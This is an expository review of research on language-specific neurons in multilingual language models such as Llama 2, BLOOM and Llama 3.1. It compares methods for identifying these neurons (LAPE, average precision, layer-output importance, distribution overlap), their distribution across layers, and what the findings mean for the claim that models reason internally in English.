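# Language-specific neurons and the translate-reason-translate account of multilingual language models

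## Neurons, layers and the claim that models work in English

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Most such models learn from many languages, in very unequal amounts, and use the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for all of them. But some units, called language-specific neurons, respond mainly to one language. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to find these neurons in several openly available models. When they switched off the neurons for one language, the models became worse at that language but mostly kept their ability in the others.

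Many researchers connect these neurons with the broader translate-reason-translate account of multilingual models. On this account, the early layers convert the input into English or something close to it, the middle layers do the task, and the late layers convert the result back. The account has several versions, which differ on what happens in the middle layers.

### A model trained almost entirely on English

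The puzzle behind this work comes from training data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on a family of open models, breaks down the training corpus by language. English made up 89.70%, and another 8.38% had no identified language, partly because some of it was programming code. German made up 0.17%, French 0.16%, Chinese, Spanish and Russian 0.13% each, Japanese 0.10% and Indonesian 0.03%. Meta warned that the model might not be suitable for languages other than English.

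The model handles other languages better than those figures suggest. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama 2, on reading comprehension. It scored about 57% in English and about 54% on average in the other languages. The gap was wider on school mathematics, at roughly 20% against 13%.

The size of the training corpus is part of the explanation. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that Llama 2 trained on two trillion tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), so 0.17% comes to about 3.4 billion German tokens and 0.13% to about 2.6 billion Chinese ones. Still, the corpus holds more than 500 times as much English as German, and much of what the model can do in German presumably rests on what it learned from English. The question is how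 the model applies that learning to German.

Llama 2 is unusual mainly because its developer published the language breakdown of its training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the training mix of widely used open models from the languages of text they generate at random, and finds that they are also strongly biased toward English.

### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

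Wendler and colleagues examined what happens inside the model with a prompt that lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives the French word "fleur", the label for Chinese, and an opening quotation mark. The correct continuation is 花 ("flower").

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000. A token can be a word, a fragment or a single character. For each one the model looks up a vector, which in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 is a list of 4,096 numbers. That vector is the token's starting hidden state. The model then passes all the hidden states through 32 layers, and each layer adds something to them:

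$$\text{new state}_{i} = \text{old state}_{i} + u_{i}$$

Here *i* is the position in the prompt and *u* is the update that the layer computes for that position, using only the old states of the current token and earlier ones. This restriction is the defining feature of a decoder-only transformer. Layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so whatever an early layer writes can persist to the end unless a later layer cancels it.

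Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, it scores how relevant every earlier token is, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. The last token of the example is only a quotation mark, so any information at that position about flowers or Chinese came through attention.

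The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Llama 2 and many later models use a gated design from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \left(\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\right)W_2, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The input *x* is the hidden state after attention, rescaled to a standard size. The matrices *W* and *V* each turn it into a longer list, of about 11,000 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model. ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and *W*₂ brings the result back to 4,096 numbers. Swish leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Shazeer adopted gating because models with it predicted text slightly better, but had no explanation for the improvement.

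A feed-forward neuron is one entry in that longer list. Write $w_k$ and $v_k$ for the *k*-th columns of *W* and *V*, and $r_k$ for the *k*-th row of *W*₂. Neuron *k* then contributes

$$a_k\,(x \cdot v_k)\,r_k, \qquad a_k = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot w_k)$$

and the output of the feed-forward part is the sum of these contributions. The number $a_k$ is the neuron's activation, a single value for each token. The direction $r_k$ never changes, so a neuron can only add more or less of one fixed vector, or subtract it. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 such neurons in the smallest Llama 2 and 2.29 million in the largest. They treat a neuron as active when $a_k$ is above zero. That is a convention: Swish dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so an "inactive" neuron can still contribute a little.

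Deactivation means replacing $a_k$ while the model runs. Zero deactivation sets $a_k$ to zero, which removes the neuron's whole contribution. Mean replacement sets it to the neuron's average value on other languages, which disturbs the later layers less. Zhao and colleagues define a neuron more broadly, as a row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention, and deactivate it by setting those weights to zero. Their percentages of language-specific neurons therefore cannot be compared with those of Tang's group.

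After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token *t* a score $z_t$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

In the example, 花 ranks highest. Researchers can also apply this final step to the hidden state of an earlier layer, a technique known as the logit lens.

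The same probabilities provide the usual measure of damage. Researchers run real text through the model and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Prediction loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is its exponential:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = e^{L}$$

A model that gave every actual token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Raw perplexities do not compare well between languages because the tokenizer splits text in some languages into many more tokens than in others, so it is more informative to measure the change within one language after an intervention. A rise shows that prediction got worse, but not whether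 the model lost the grammar, the vocabulary, or the ability to follow the text at all.

### Three versions of the account

The idea that multilingual models work internally in English had some practical support before anyone looked inside the models. Users could often improve a model's answers in other languages by having it translate the question into English first. Wendler and colleagues asked whether models do something similar unprompted.

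In February 2024, Zhao and colleagues proposed the most literal version of the claim that models work in English. They decoded the hidden states of each layer into vocabulary tokens and sorted the tokens into English and non-English. For non-English questions, the tokens were mostly non-English at first, largely English in the middle layers, and non-English again near the end. From this they proposed that the model converts the question into English, solves it in English, and produces the answer in the original language. They assign the English reasoning in the middle stage to attention, but they let the feed-forward parts supply knowledge from many languages. They are also inconsistent about the first stage, which they elsewhere describe as producing a "unified representation" that need not be English.

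**A shared concept space nearer to English.** Wendler's group, in the same month, also found English words in the middle layers but explained them differently. They picture the hidden state as a point on a globe. The vectors for output words lie around the equator, with English on one side and Chinese on the other, and a separate axis tracks meaning. In the middle layers, the point sits near a concept, such as sweetness, and the closest word is the English one because so much of the training data was English. The last layers then rotate the point toward the Chinese word. On this view, English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense", and the model never composes an English translation. Tang and colleagues interpret their neurons in a way that falls somewhere between this view and literal translation. In their account, the bottom layers bring every language into the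 semantic space of a well-resourced one, such as English, and the top layers map the content back to each language's vocabulary.

Later work questioned whether the middle layers are language-neutral. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained simple classifiers to distinguish five languages using the hidden states of six models. Average accuracy across layers ranged from 85.5% to 96.2%, compared with 20% for guessing. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, did the same for about 200 languages in one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Their classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, stayed between 0.88 and 0.91 in every layer. Without denying that the middle layers hold shared concepts, Martins and Dunn argue that language identity is stronger in some layers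 than others but remains a major organizing factor in all of them.

This position is closer to the concept-space version than the papers' titles suggest. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so a model that will answer in Chinese must carry that information through every layer, in at least one position of the prompt, whichever version is right. Wendler's group places information about the target language inside its concept space. Finding that the language is readable in a middle layer is therefore expected under any version. The stronger claim that needs testing is that middle layers process the same content differently depending on its language.

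The versions lead to the following expectations.

| | Literal translation into English | Shared concept space nearer to English | Shared space with language identity throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of language-specific neurons | Mostly in early and late layers; middle layers rely on English machinery, with other languages present mainly in feed-forward knowledge | Mostly in early and late layers; few neurons specific to any language in the middle, English included | Possibly more at both ends, but some at every depth |
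| Effect of deactivation | Losing early neurons harms comprehension of one language; losing English machinery in the middle harms all languages | Early and late losses harm one language; losing shared middle neurons harms all, while losing English-specific ones harms mainly English | Losing one language's neurons in the middle harms that language in particular |
| Readouts from middle layers | English words that amount to a translation of the input or answer | English words with the right meaning, as the nearest labels for a concept | Language of the input or output recoverable, even where English words rank highest |

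Several of the best-known findings fit more than one account. Both literal translation and a concept space would produce the concentration of language-specific neurons that Tang's group reported at both ends of the network. Both could also produce English words in the middle layers. A better test is whether the model's answer to a French question depends on components that serve English in particular, or only on components that every language shares.

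"English" here stands for whichever language dominates training. Zhao and colleagues found that in Chinese Llama, an English-Chinese bilingual model, Chinese replaced English as the main language for reasoning. A concept space could lean toward Chinese as easily as toward English, so this result does not show which version of the claim is correct.

### Active, readable and needed

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three kinds of evidence as interchangeable. A neuron is active for French if it switches on for French text and rarely for anything else. This is only a correlation, because later layers may not use the neuron's output, or other neurons may do the same job. Information is readable if a classifier can recover it from a hidden state, but the researcher trained that classifier, and the model itself may have no mechanism that does the same thing. A component is needed if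 the model does worse without it. Only this last kind of evidence comes from intervening on the model, and it can also mislead. Other components may compensate for the one removed and hide the model's normal reliance on it, and a crude deletion may damage abilities unrelated to language.

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) found that neurons can be active for a language without being needed for a test in it. When they zeroed the neurons in the smallest Llama 2 that the activity-based method of Tang's group had picked out for Vietnamese, the score on a Vietnamese reading test rose slightly, from 0.372 to 0.383. When they instead chose neurons by estimated contribution to the model's output, the score fell to 0.223. But zeroing those neurons also cut an English exam score from 0.458 to 0.352, so their role was not limited to Vietnamese. Tang's group had measured clear rises in perplexity with their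 own selection, which suggests that a neuron can matter for predicting text in a language without mattering for a multiple-choice test in it.

A direction that distinguishes languages can also be readable at a layer where the model doesn't need it. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a direction in the hidden states of Qwen 3.5-2B that distinguishes Chinese from English, and removed it one layer at a time while the model answered Chinese prompts. Removing it in early and middle layers had no effect, and Chinese characters still made up 89% of the output. Removing it at the last layer cut them to about 18%, and the model shifted to English. The middle layers may still use language information, because deleting a single direction may leave enough of the signal behind. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a newly trained classifier could still identify the language after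 a whole set of estimated language directions had been removed.

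## How language-specific neurons are identified

Researchers find language-specific neurons by running text in several languages through a model, recording a number for each neuron in each language, and keeping the neurons whose numbers pass a cut-off. Methods differ in which number they record, and one well-known method does not compare languages. So the same neuron can be classed as French-specific under one method and general-purpose under another.

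### How often a neuron is active

Tang and colleagues count how often each feed-forward neuron is active in each language. Their score is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They sampled 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages (English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese). They mostly used models without chat training, because such training might add effects of its own. For neuron *j* and language *k*, the activation probability is the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero:

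$$p_j^k = P(a_j > 0 \mid \text{language } k)$$

They then divide the neuron's probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one, and take the entropy, which measures how evenly the activity spreads over the languages:

$$q_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_m p_j^m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k q_j^k \ln q_j^k$$

Suppose there are only three languages, and a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens, 3% of English tokens and 2% of Chinese tokens. The probabilities sum to 0.65, so the normalised values are 0.923, 0.046 and 0.031, and the entropy is

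$$0.923 \times 0.080 + 0.046 \times 3.08 + 0.031 \times 3.48 \approx 0.32$$

The score is in nats because the logarithms are natural. The maximum for three languages is ln 3, or about 1.10, which a neuron reaches when it is active equally often in all of them. If this neuron were also active on 58% of English tokens, its score would rise to 0.77. With seven languages the maximum is 1.95, and a neuron active equally often in two of them and never in the others scores 0.69. That is still low, so LAPE selects neurons for pairs of languages as well as for single languages.

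Normalising discards the overall level of activity. A neuron active on 6%, 0.3% and 0.2% of tokens has the same entropy as the one above. LAPE therefore also requires the neuron's activation probability in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In the largest Llama 2 this threshold is 0.515, so the neuron at 60% passes and the one at 6% fails.

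The selected neurons are the 1% with the lowest entropy. Tang and colleagues describe this cut before the activity threshold, but they must have applied the threshold first. They end up with about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in the largest Llama 2, which is a full 1%, and applying the threshold after the cut would have left fewer. A public reimplementation, *lsn-analysis / identify.py*, also filters by activity first.

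Each selected neuron then belongs to every language in which it exceeds the threshold. The counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, an average of about 1.5 languages per neuron. Chinese and Japanese share roughly a quarter of their neurons, probably because they also share many characters.

Because of the activity threshold, a LAPE neuron in the largest Llama 2 is active on more than half of all tokens in at least one language. A neuron that responded only to a single French word would have zero entropy but fail the threshold. LAPE neurons therefore probably respond to something present throughout most of a text, such as its script or grammar.

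The procedure always selects 1% of the neurons, so it returns 23,000 from this model however specialised they are. The total therefore does not measure how much of the model is language-specific. The only finding is how the selected neurons are divided among languages and layers.

The score also depends on which languages the researchers include, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. If the French neuron were active on 55% of Italian tokens, adding Italian to the three-language example would raise the neuron's entropy from 0.32 to 0.86 without any change to the model.

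Tang's group compared LAPE with several alternatives. The simplest keeps any neuron that is active on more than 95% of a language's tokens, so a neuron that is almost always active would qualify for every language. Another computes the entropy from average activation values instead of probabilities. Another uses weight changes instead of activations. It trains a copy of the model on instructions in each language, then looks for weights that change little for one or two languages and a lot for the rest.

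### Each neuron as a language detector

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how well each neuron could detect one language. They used 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese), half from a set of paraphrases and half from a set of translations. For each text, they averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens.

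To find French neurons, they label the 500 French texts as positive and the other 2,500 as negative, and rank all 3,000 by the neuron's average. The score is average precision. Going down the ranking, one stops at each French text and notes what share of the texts so far are French, then averages those 500 shares:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{r=1}^{500} \frac{r}{\text{rank of the } r\text{th French text}}$$

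A neuron that ranks all the French texts first scores 1. A neuron with no relation to French scores about 0.17, because one text in six is French. The lowest possible score is about 0.09, for a neuron that ranks all the French texts last.

A neuron whose output drops for French can separate it from other languages as cleanly as one whose output rises. Kojima and colleagues therefore keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. The older technique they adapted, which finds neurons tied to particular word meanings, kept only the highest-scoring neurons. When they plotted the outputs, the top neurons tended to have positive values in their language and the bottom ones negative values. The bottom group can also have more effect on what the model writes. In one BLOOM model, forcing the top 1,000 Chinese neurons to activate produced Chinese in 1% of texts, while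 forcing the bottom 1,000 produced it in 89%.

LAPE has no equivalent of the bottom group. With six languages, a neuron that is silent for French and equally active for the other five has an entropy of 1.61 out of a possible 1.79, so it looks almost perfectly general.

The older technique also used a neuron's highest activation in a text. Kojima's group switched to the average to find neurons that respond consistently from token to token, since a text's language is present throughout, while a word meaning may appear only once.

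The two groups also count different things as neurons. Kojima and colleagues list 1,359,872 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while Tang and colleagues count about 352,000. The larger figure matches the number of outputs from all the weight matrices in the model's 32 layers, including those in attention. Two thousand neurons is 0.15% of that larger Llama 2 count, but 0.9% of the total in the smaller XGLM-564M. As with LAPE, the researchers choose how many neurons to select.

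The study found very little overlap between languages. In XGLM-564M, no two languages shared more than 93 of their 2,000 neurons, or just under 5%. This is partly because the scoring rule penalizes neurons that respond to a second language. A neuron that responded equally to Chinese and Japanese would mix the two sets of texts at the top of its ranking and score about 0.5 for each, lower than any neuron that picked out Chinese alone. LAPE has no such penalty, which helps explain why Tang's group found much more overlap between Chinese and Japanese.

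### How much a neuron changes its layer's output

An activation is only one factor in a neuron's contribution. Zhao and colleagues measure the contribution itself. They compute a layer's output for a document with and without the neuron, and take the distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_{\setminus N}(h) - T(h) \rVert_2$$

Here *T* is the layer, *h* is the set of hidden states that enter it for document *c*, and $T_{\setminus N}$ is the same layer with the neuron's weights set to zero.

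For a feed-forward neuron this simplifies. Deleting neuron *k* removes exactly its contribution, $a_k (x \cdot v_k)\, r_k$, so its importance for a single token is

$$|a_k (x \cdot v_k)| \, \lVert r_k \rVert$$

A negative activation counts as much as a positive one of the same size. The formula also allows the importance of every neuron in the layer to be computed at once, without rerunning the layer for each neuron. The word "parallel" in the method's name, parallel language-specific neuron detection, refers to this simultaneous computation, not to parallel texts in different languages.

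Zhao and colleagues define neurons so broadly that they count a feed-forward unit more than once, even though deleting its column of *V* has the same effect as deleting its row of *W*₂. In attention, they calculate importance the same way for the matrix that produces the vectors to be averaged. For the two matrices that produce the relevance scores, they approximate importance by the change in the attention weights. Those weights sum to one and hidden states do not, so an importance of 0.5 means different things in different parts of the layer.

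A neuron then counts as French if its importance reaches a preset threshold ε for every document in a French corpus:

$$\{N : \mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) \geq \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } c \in C_{\text{French}}\}$$

The corpora are web text, with 180,000 documents in English, 50,000 in French, 30,000 in German, and 20,000 each in Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Zhao and colleagues chose these sizes to cover most of each language's vocabulary. But a neuron that falls short on even one document is excluded, so each added document makes the test stricter, and the test is strictest for English.

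This definition is applied to each language separately, so a neuron that mattered in every document the model processed would qualify as a French, a Chinese and an English neuron. The formula selects neurons that are consistently important in a language, but whether they are specific to that language depends on the model.

The appendices to the paper partly answer it. Zhao and colleagues compare the sets for each pair of languages using the share of one language's neurons that also appear in the other's:

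$$\mathrm{overlap}(x, y) = \frac{|N_x \cap N_y|}{|N_y|}$$

Related languages, such as French and Spanish, had more overlap between their sets of neurons. Overlap was lower in BLOOMZ, a model meant to cover 46 languages, than in Vicuna or Mistral. The neurons common to all the languages made up 0.02% of Mistral's neurons. The set for a single language is around 0.13%, so roughly one in seven neurons in a typical set belongs to every language's set.

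Most of the neurons are therefore not universal, even though the formula would admit universal ones. The every-document rule probably helps exclude them. A neuron that handles dates or arithmetic will fail the rule in any language because some documents contain neither, while one that handles French articles and prepositions will pass it in French. The sets still contain neurons that the model also uses for English. Zhao and colleagues argue from a deactivation test on mathematics that these are not general reasoning neurons, but their presence makes it harder to interpret a fall in English performance after researchers switch off a supposedly French set.

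Importance in this sense measures only the change in the layer's own output. Later layers may cancel a large change or be unaffected by it, so Le and Li instead trace relevance back from the model's final output.

### Neurons that several languages share

Many neurons serve several languages but not every language. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave these neurons their own category early on. They compared each neuron's responses to the same input in different languages and classified it as shared by all the languages, shared by some, or specific to one. They classified neurons separately for each input, so a neuron's category could change from one input to another.

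Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, drew a similar distinction for each neuron as a whole. They start from LAPE and subtract a term for the neuron's highest activation probability in any language:

$$\text{score}_j = -\sum_k q_j^k \ln q_j^k \; - \; \lambda \max_k p_j^k$$

The extra term favours neurons that are very active in at least one language. An automatic procedure sets λ at a value that keeps neurons active in every language out of the selection. As in LAPE, the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores go through. The next step is to count the languages in which each one is highly active:

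$$N_j = \sum_k \mathbb{1}\,(p_j^k > \tau)$$

The threshold τ marks the top 5% of all activation probabilities. A neuron is language-specific if its activation probability exceeds τ in exactly one language, language-related if it does so in more than one language but not all, and general if it does so in every language.

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to two 7-billion-parameter models built for multilingual mathematics, in ten languages that included Swahili, Thai and Bengali. They measured neuron activity on answers to maths problems instead of ordinary prose. In the main model, a language other than English had on average 613 specific neurons and 2,006 related ones, so it shared more than three quarters of its neurons with at least one other language.

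When the selection was repeated on a second set of maths problems, 81% of the specific neurons and 92% of the related ones stayed the same. The selection is therefore reasonably stable across the two datasets, but both contain school mathematics, so it is unclear how many of these neurons would also be selected using news or fiction.

A small change in how often a neuron is active in one language can move it into a different category. If τ were 0.515, a neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 51% of Spanish tokens would count as specific to French, but a slight rise in Spanish would make it language-related. LAPE has the same problem when it assigns neurons to languages, but there the change only adds a second language label.

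### Comparing whole distributions

LAPE and the three-way split both reduce a neuron's behaviour to a yes or no for each token. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), from September, uses all of the activation values, negative ones included. For each neuron, the method builds a histogram of activations in each language, with 400 bins and 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per language. The languages are the seven that Tang's group used. It then measures how much the histograms for each pair of languages overlap:

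$$O_j(k, m) = \int \min\{f_{j,k}(v),\ f_{j,m}(v)\}\,dv$$

Here *k* and *m* are the two languages, and $f_{j,k}(v)$ is the density of activation value *v* for neuron *j* in language *k*. The overlap ranges from 0, when the distributions have no values in common, to 1, when they are identical.

Next the method divides the seven languages into two groups. Of the 63 possible splits, it picks the one with the smallest maximum overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. The smaller group becomes the neuron's candidate languages. The neuron passes if the maximum overlap is no higher than a threshold, which the study sets at the 1st percentile of the neurons' overlaps, or about 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B, its main model. A neuron that passes is called single-language if the smaller group contains one language, and multi-language otherwise.

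The study describes four patterns among the neurons that pass:

- The neuron is positive for one language and negative for the rest. LAPE can find these.
- It is negative for one language and positive for the rest. The entropy is then close to its maximum, so LAPE misses it.
- It is positive for every language, but its values are clearly higher or lower in one. The activation probabilities are nearly equal, so LAPE misses this too.
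- It is negative for every language, with one set apart. No language reaches LAPE's activity threshold.

The negative values cover a narrow band, since Swish never goes below about −0.28. But multiplying by $x \cdot v_k$ can turn a small difference in the activation into a larger one in the output.

A more basic weakness of LAPE is that it ignores that multiplication, using only $a_k$ and not the product $a_k(x \cdot v_k)$. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shows that applying LAPE to the product fails because, averaged over the neurons in a layer, the product is positive about half the time at every depth and in every language. The entropies then cluster near the maximum and provide little information about any neuron. The overlap method still works on the product, though less well than on the activation.

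Most of the design choices have little effect on which neurons are identified. Using anywhere from 50 to 800 bins gave almost the same neurons, as did three other measures of how much two distributions differ in shape. Two measures that also account for the distance between values gave different sets, with only about half the neurons in common. These measures gave higher scores to neurons whose activations vary a lot, whether or not the languages separate cleanly.

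### One neuron under five definitions

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a neuron is active on 98% of tokens in each of French, English and Chinese. Its activation is around 2.0 in French and around 0.5 in the other two languages, and the French values rarely overlap with the others.

| Method | Result for this neuron | Meaning of "specific" |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE | Rejected: equal probabilities give the maximum entropy, 1.10 | Often active in one or two languages and much less often in the others |
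| Average precision | French, with a score of 1 or close to it | Average output separates one language's texts from all others |
| Change in layer output | French only, all three languages or none, depending on ε | Large contribution in every document of the language, whatever happens elsewhere |
| Specific, related or general | General: above the threshold in all three languages | Often active in exactly one language |
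| Distribution overlap | French single-language neuron | Values in one language stand apart from the rest, whether higher or lower |

The neuron from the first worked example shows the reverse. It easily passes LAPE, with activity on 60% of French tokens, 3% of English tokens and 2% of Chinese tokens. But it is inactive on 40% of French tokens and 97% of English ones. If its inactive values look the same in both languages, those tokens alone produce an overlap of 0.40, and the active tokens can add up to 0.03. At 0.43, the neuron would just fail the overlap test for Llama 3.1 8B.

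Such disagreements are common in practice. In that model, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compared 4,587 neurons from LAPE with 2,972 single-language neurons from its own overlap method, and only 989 were on both lists. Part of the gap arises because LAPE's list also includes neurons shared between languages. But the overlap method found only 654 multi-language neurons, so even if all of them were on LAPE's list, it would have found at most 36% of the neurons on that list.

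The study's counts for each language are below. Its version of LAPE assigns each neuron to only one language, while the multi-language column counts a neuron once for each of its languages.

| Language | LAPE | Specific, in the three-way split | Overlap: single-language | Overlap: multi-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 28 | 188 | 76 |
| Chinese | 715 | 107 | 27 | 376 |
| French | 822 | 481 | 780 | 198 |
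| Spanish | 619 | 318 | 616 | 220 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 105 | 199 | 148 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 540 | 915 | 84 |
| Japanese | 871 | 235 | 247 | 371 |

In the same model and with the same seven languages, LAPE identifies 715 Chinese neurons, while the overlap method identifies 27 that are specific to Chinese. The overlap method assigns 93% of its Chinese neurons to groups of languages, most often Chinese with Japanese. Whether a model has "hundreds of Chinese neurons" may therefore depend on whether neurons shared with Japanese count as Chinese.

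### Why English seems to have so few neurons

English has fewer language-specific neurons than other languages in nearly all of these studies. Tang and colleagues found 836 English neurons in the largest Llama 2 model, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. In the maths model that Zhang and colleagues studied, English had 46 language-specific neurons on average, compared with 613 for other languages.

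Tang's group speculate that a model's dominant language needs fewer dedicated neurons. Zhang and colleagues speculate that English has plenty of neurons but shares them with almost every other language, so they fall into the general category.

The overlap method finds 188 single-language English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, three times as many as LAPE does. About 70% of them have a negative average activation on English text, and the average across all 188 is 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other six languages. Most of these "English" neurons are therefore inactive on English and active on the other languages, so they could equally be called non-English neurons. LAPE cannot find such neurons, but this explains only part of the shortage, because English still has the fewest neurons of the seven languages when the single-language and multi-language counts are added together.

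Zhao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that English has the most language-specific neurons. They infer this from their overlap charts, where other languages' neurons cover only a small share of the English set. Their definition allows this result because a neuron that is important for English stays on the English list even if other languages use it too.

If a model translated every question into English and reasoned there, its English neurons would be active whatever language the question was in. LAPE would give those neurons an entropy near the maximum and exclude them. It would also exclude neurons that process language-neutral concepts, since they too would be active for every language. Other methods that compare activity across input languages have the same limitation, so a low count of English neurons is equally compatible with literal translation into English and with a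 shared concept space.

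## Where language information sits across the layers

Researchers have mapped language information across a model's layers mainly by counting the language-specific neurons in each layer or by testing how well a text's language can be identified from the hidden states after each layer. The middle layers usually have very few language-specific neurons, yet the language remains easy to identify from the hidden states at every depth.

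### Neuron counts in Llama 2 and BLOOM

Tang and colleagues counted the LAPE neurons in each of the 80 layers of the largest Llama 2, and later papers usually compare their own results with these counts. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. A neuron is counted once for each language it belongs to. Tang and colleagues describe the curve as a skewed "U".

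The right side of the U contains many more language-specific neurons than the left. By their layer-by-layer counts, the first four layers hold 24% of the total, layers 5 to 47 hold 12%, and layers 48 to 80 hold 64%. The upper layers also have two peaks with different mixes of languages. In layer 60, French, Spanish and Indonesian have between 163 and 208 neurons each, while Chinese and Japanese have fewer than 60. In the last layer, Chinese has 484 and Japanese 438, about twice as many as any other language. The final peak may therefore have more to do with choosing characters in a particular script.

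Language-specific neurons have a similar distribution across the 32 layers of the smallest Llama 2. More than 1,100 are in the first layer and none are in the fourth. The upper peak is at layer 27, several layers before the last.

BLOOM, a multilingual model with a more balanced training mix, does not fit the U-shaped pattern. In the 30-layer version that Tang's group studied, nearly all of the roughly 6,070 language-specific neurons are in the last few layers. The first 20 layers hold 74, and the first four hold none.

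Kojima and colleagues ranked neurons by how well they detect one language, and did find both ends of the U in BLOOM, as well as in Llama 2 and another multilingual model, XGLM. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked neurons were mostly in the first and last few layers, while a comparison set of 1,000 neurons from the middle of the ranking was mainly in the middle layers. They conclude that the first layers turn each language into language-independent meaning and the last layers turn that meaning back into words. This is closer to the concept-space version of the account than to literal translation.

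The two groups used different sizes of BLOOM, but their different definitions of a language-specific neuron probably matter more. Kojima's group included attention outputs, as well as neurons whose output drops for a language, and LAPE covers neither. BLOOM's early layers may therefore distinguish languages in ways that LAPE does not detect.

### Newer models without the early peak

In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-Nemo 12B and two sizes of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model. In Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, the language-specific neurons cluster in layers 17 to 28 and peak at layers 27 and 28. The first half has few, apart from small rises around layers 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. The distribution is similar in the other models.

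Gurgurov's group contrast this with the earlier U shape. Llama 2 and BLOOM also have the upper cluster, but here the large early peak is missing. Their study differs from Tang's in the models, the languages and the source of the text, so it is unclear which of these differences removed the peak.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, also found a concentration in the late layers of three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. For each neuron, they measured the average size of its activation on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, then calculated each one's share of that neuron's total across the four. The neurons with the highest Spanish or Chinese shares were mostly in the final layers, while those with the highest English or code shares were spread more evenly.

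Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves the early, input-side conversion into components that all languages share, though they acknowledge that their comparison with Tang's results is indirect. Gurgurov's results count against this explanation, because the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo show the late concentration without instruction tuning.

The choice of languages can change where language-specific neurons are found in the same model. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, ran LAPE on Llama 3.1 8B with English and 11 programming languages. Most of the neurons they selected were in the first five layers, with a smaller peak around layers 18 to 22. The neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers. This distribution is nearly the reverse of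 the one Gurgurov's group found in the same model with the same basic method.

LAPE only finds neurons that separate the languages on its list. Llama 3.1 evidently has early neurons that separate kinds of code, even though few of its early neurons separate the 21 natural languages. The scarcity of early neurons for natural languages weakens one common argument for the staged account, because if every model needed many dedicated neurons to convert each input language, the early peak should appear in all of them. The newer models may convert the input with attention, with neurons that many languages share, or with neurons that LAPE misses. The late cluster is much more consistent across models, and it fits any account in which the model must finally produce words in a particular language.

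### English in the layer maps

In the largest Llama 2, English has 836 LAPE neurons, far fewer than the other languages. About three quarters of them are in the first two and last four layers, and layers 5 to 47 together have fewer than 100.

Tang's group suggested that a dominant language needs fewer dedicated neurons, and their BLOOM counts partly support this. English makes up 34% of BLOOM's training data, compared with 90% of Llama 2's, and the gap in neuron counts between English and the other languages is smaller in BLOOM. English still has the fewest neurons in BLOOM, at 445, but Vietnamese has only 551. Indonesian, the rarest of the six languages tested, has 2,823. Training share cannot be the whole explanation, because Vietnamese has fewer neurons than Spanish despite having a quarter as much training data.

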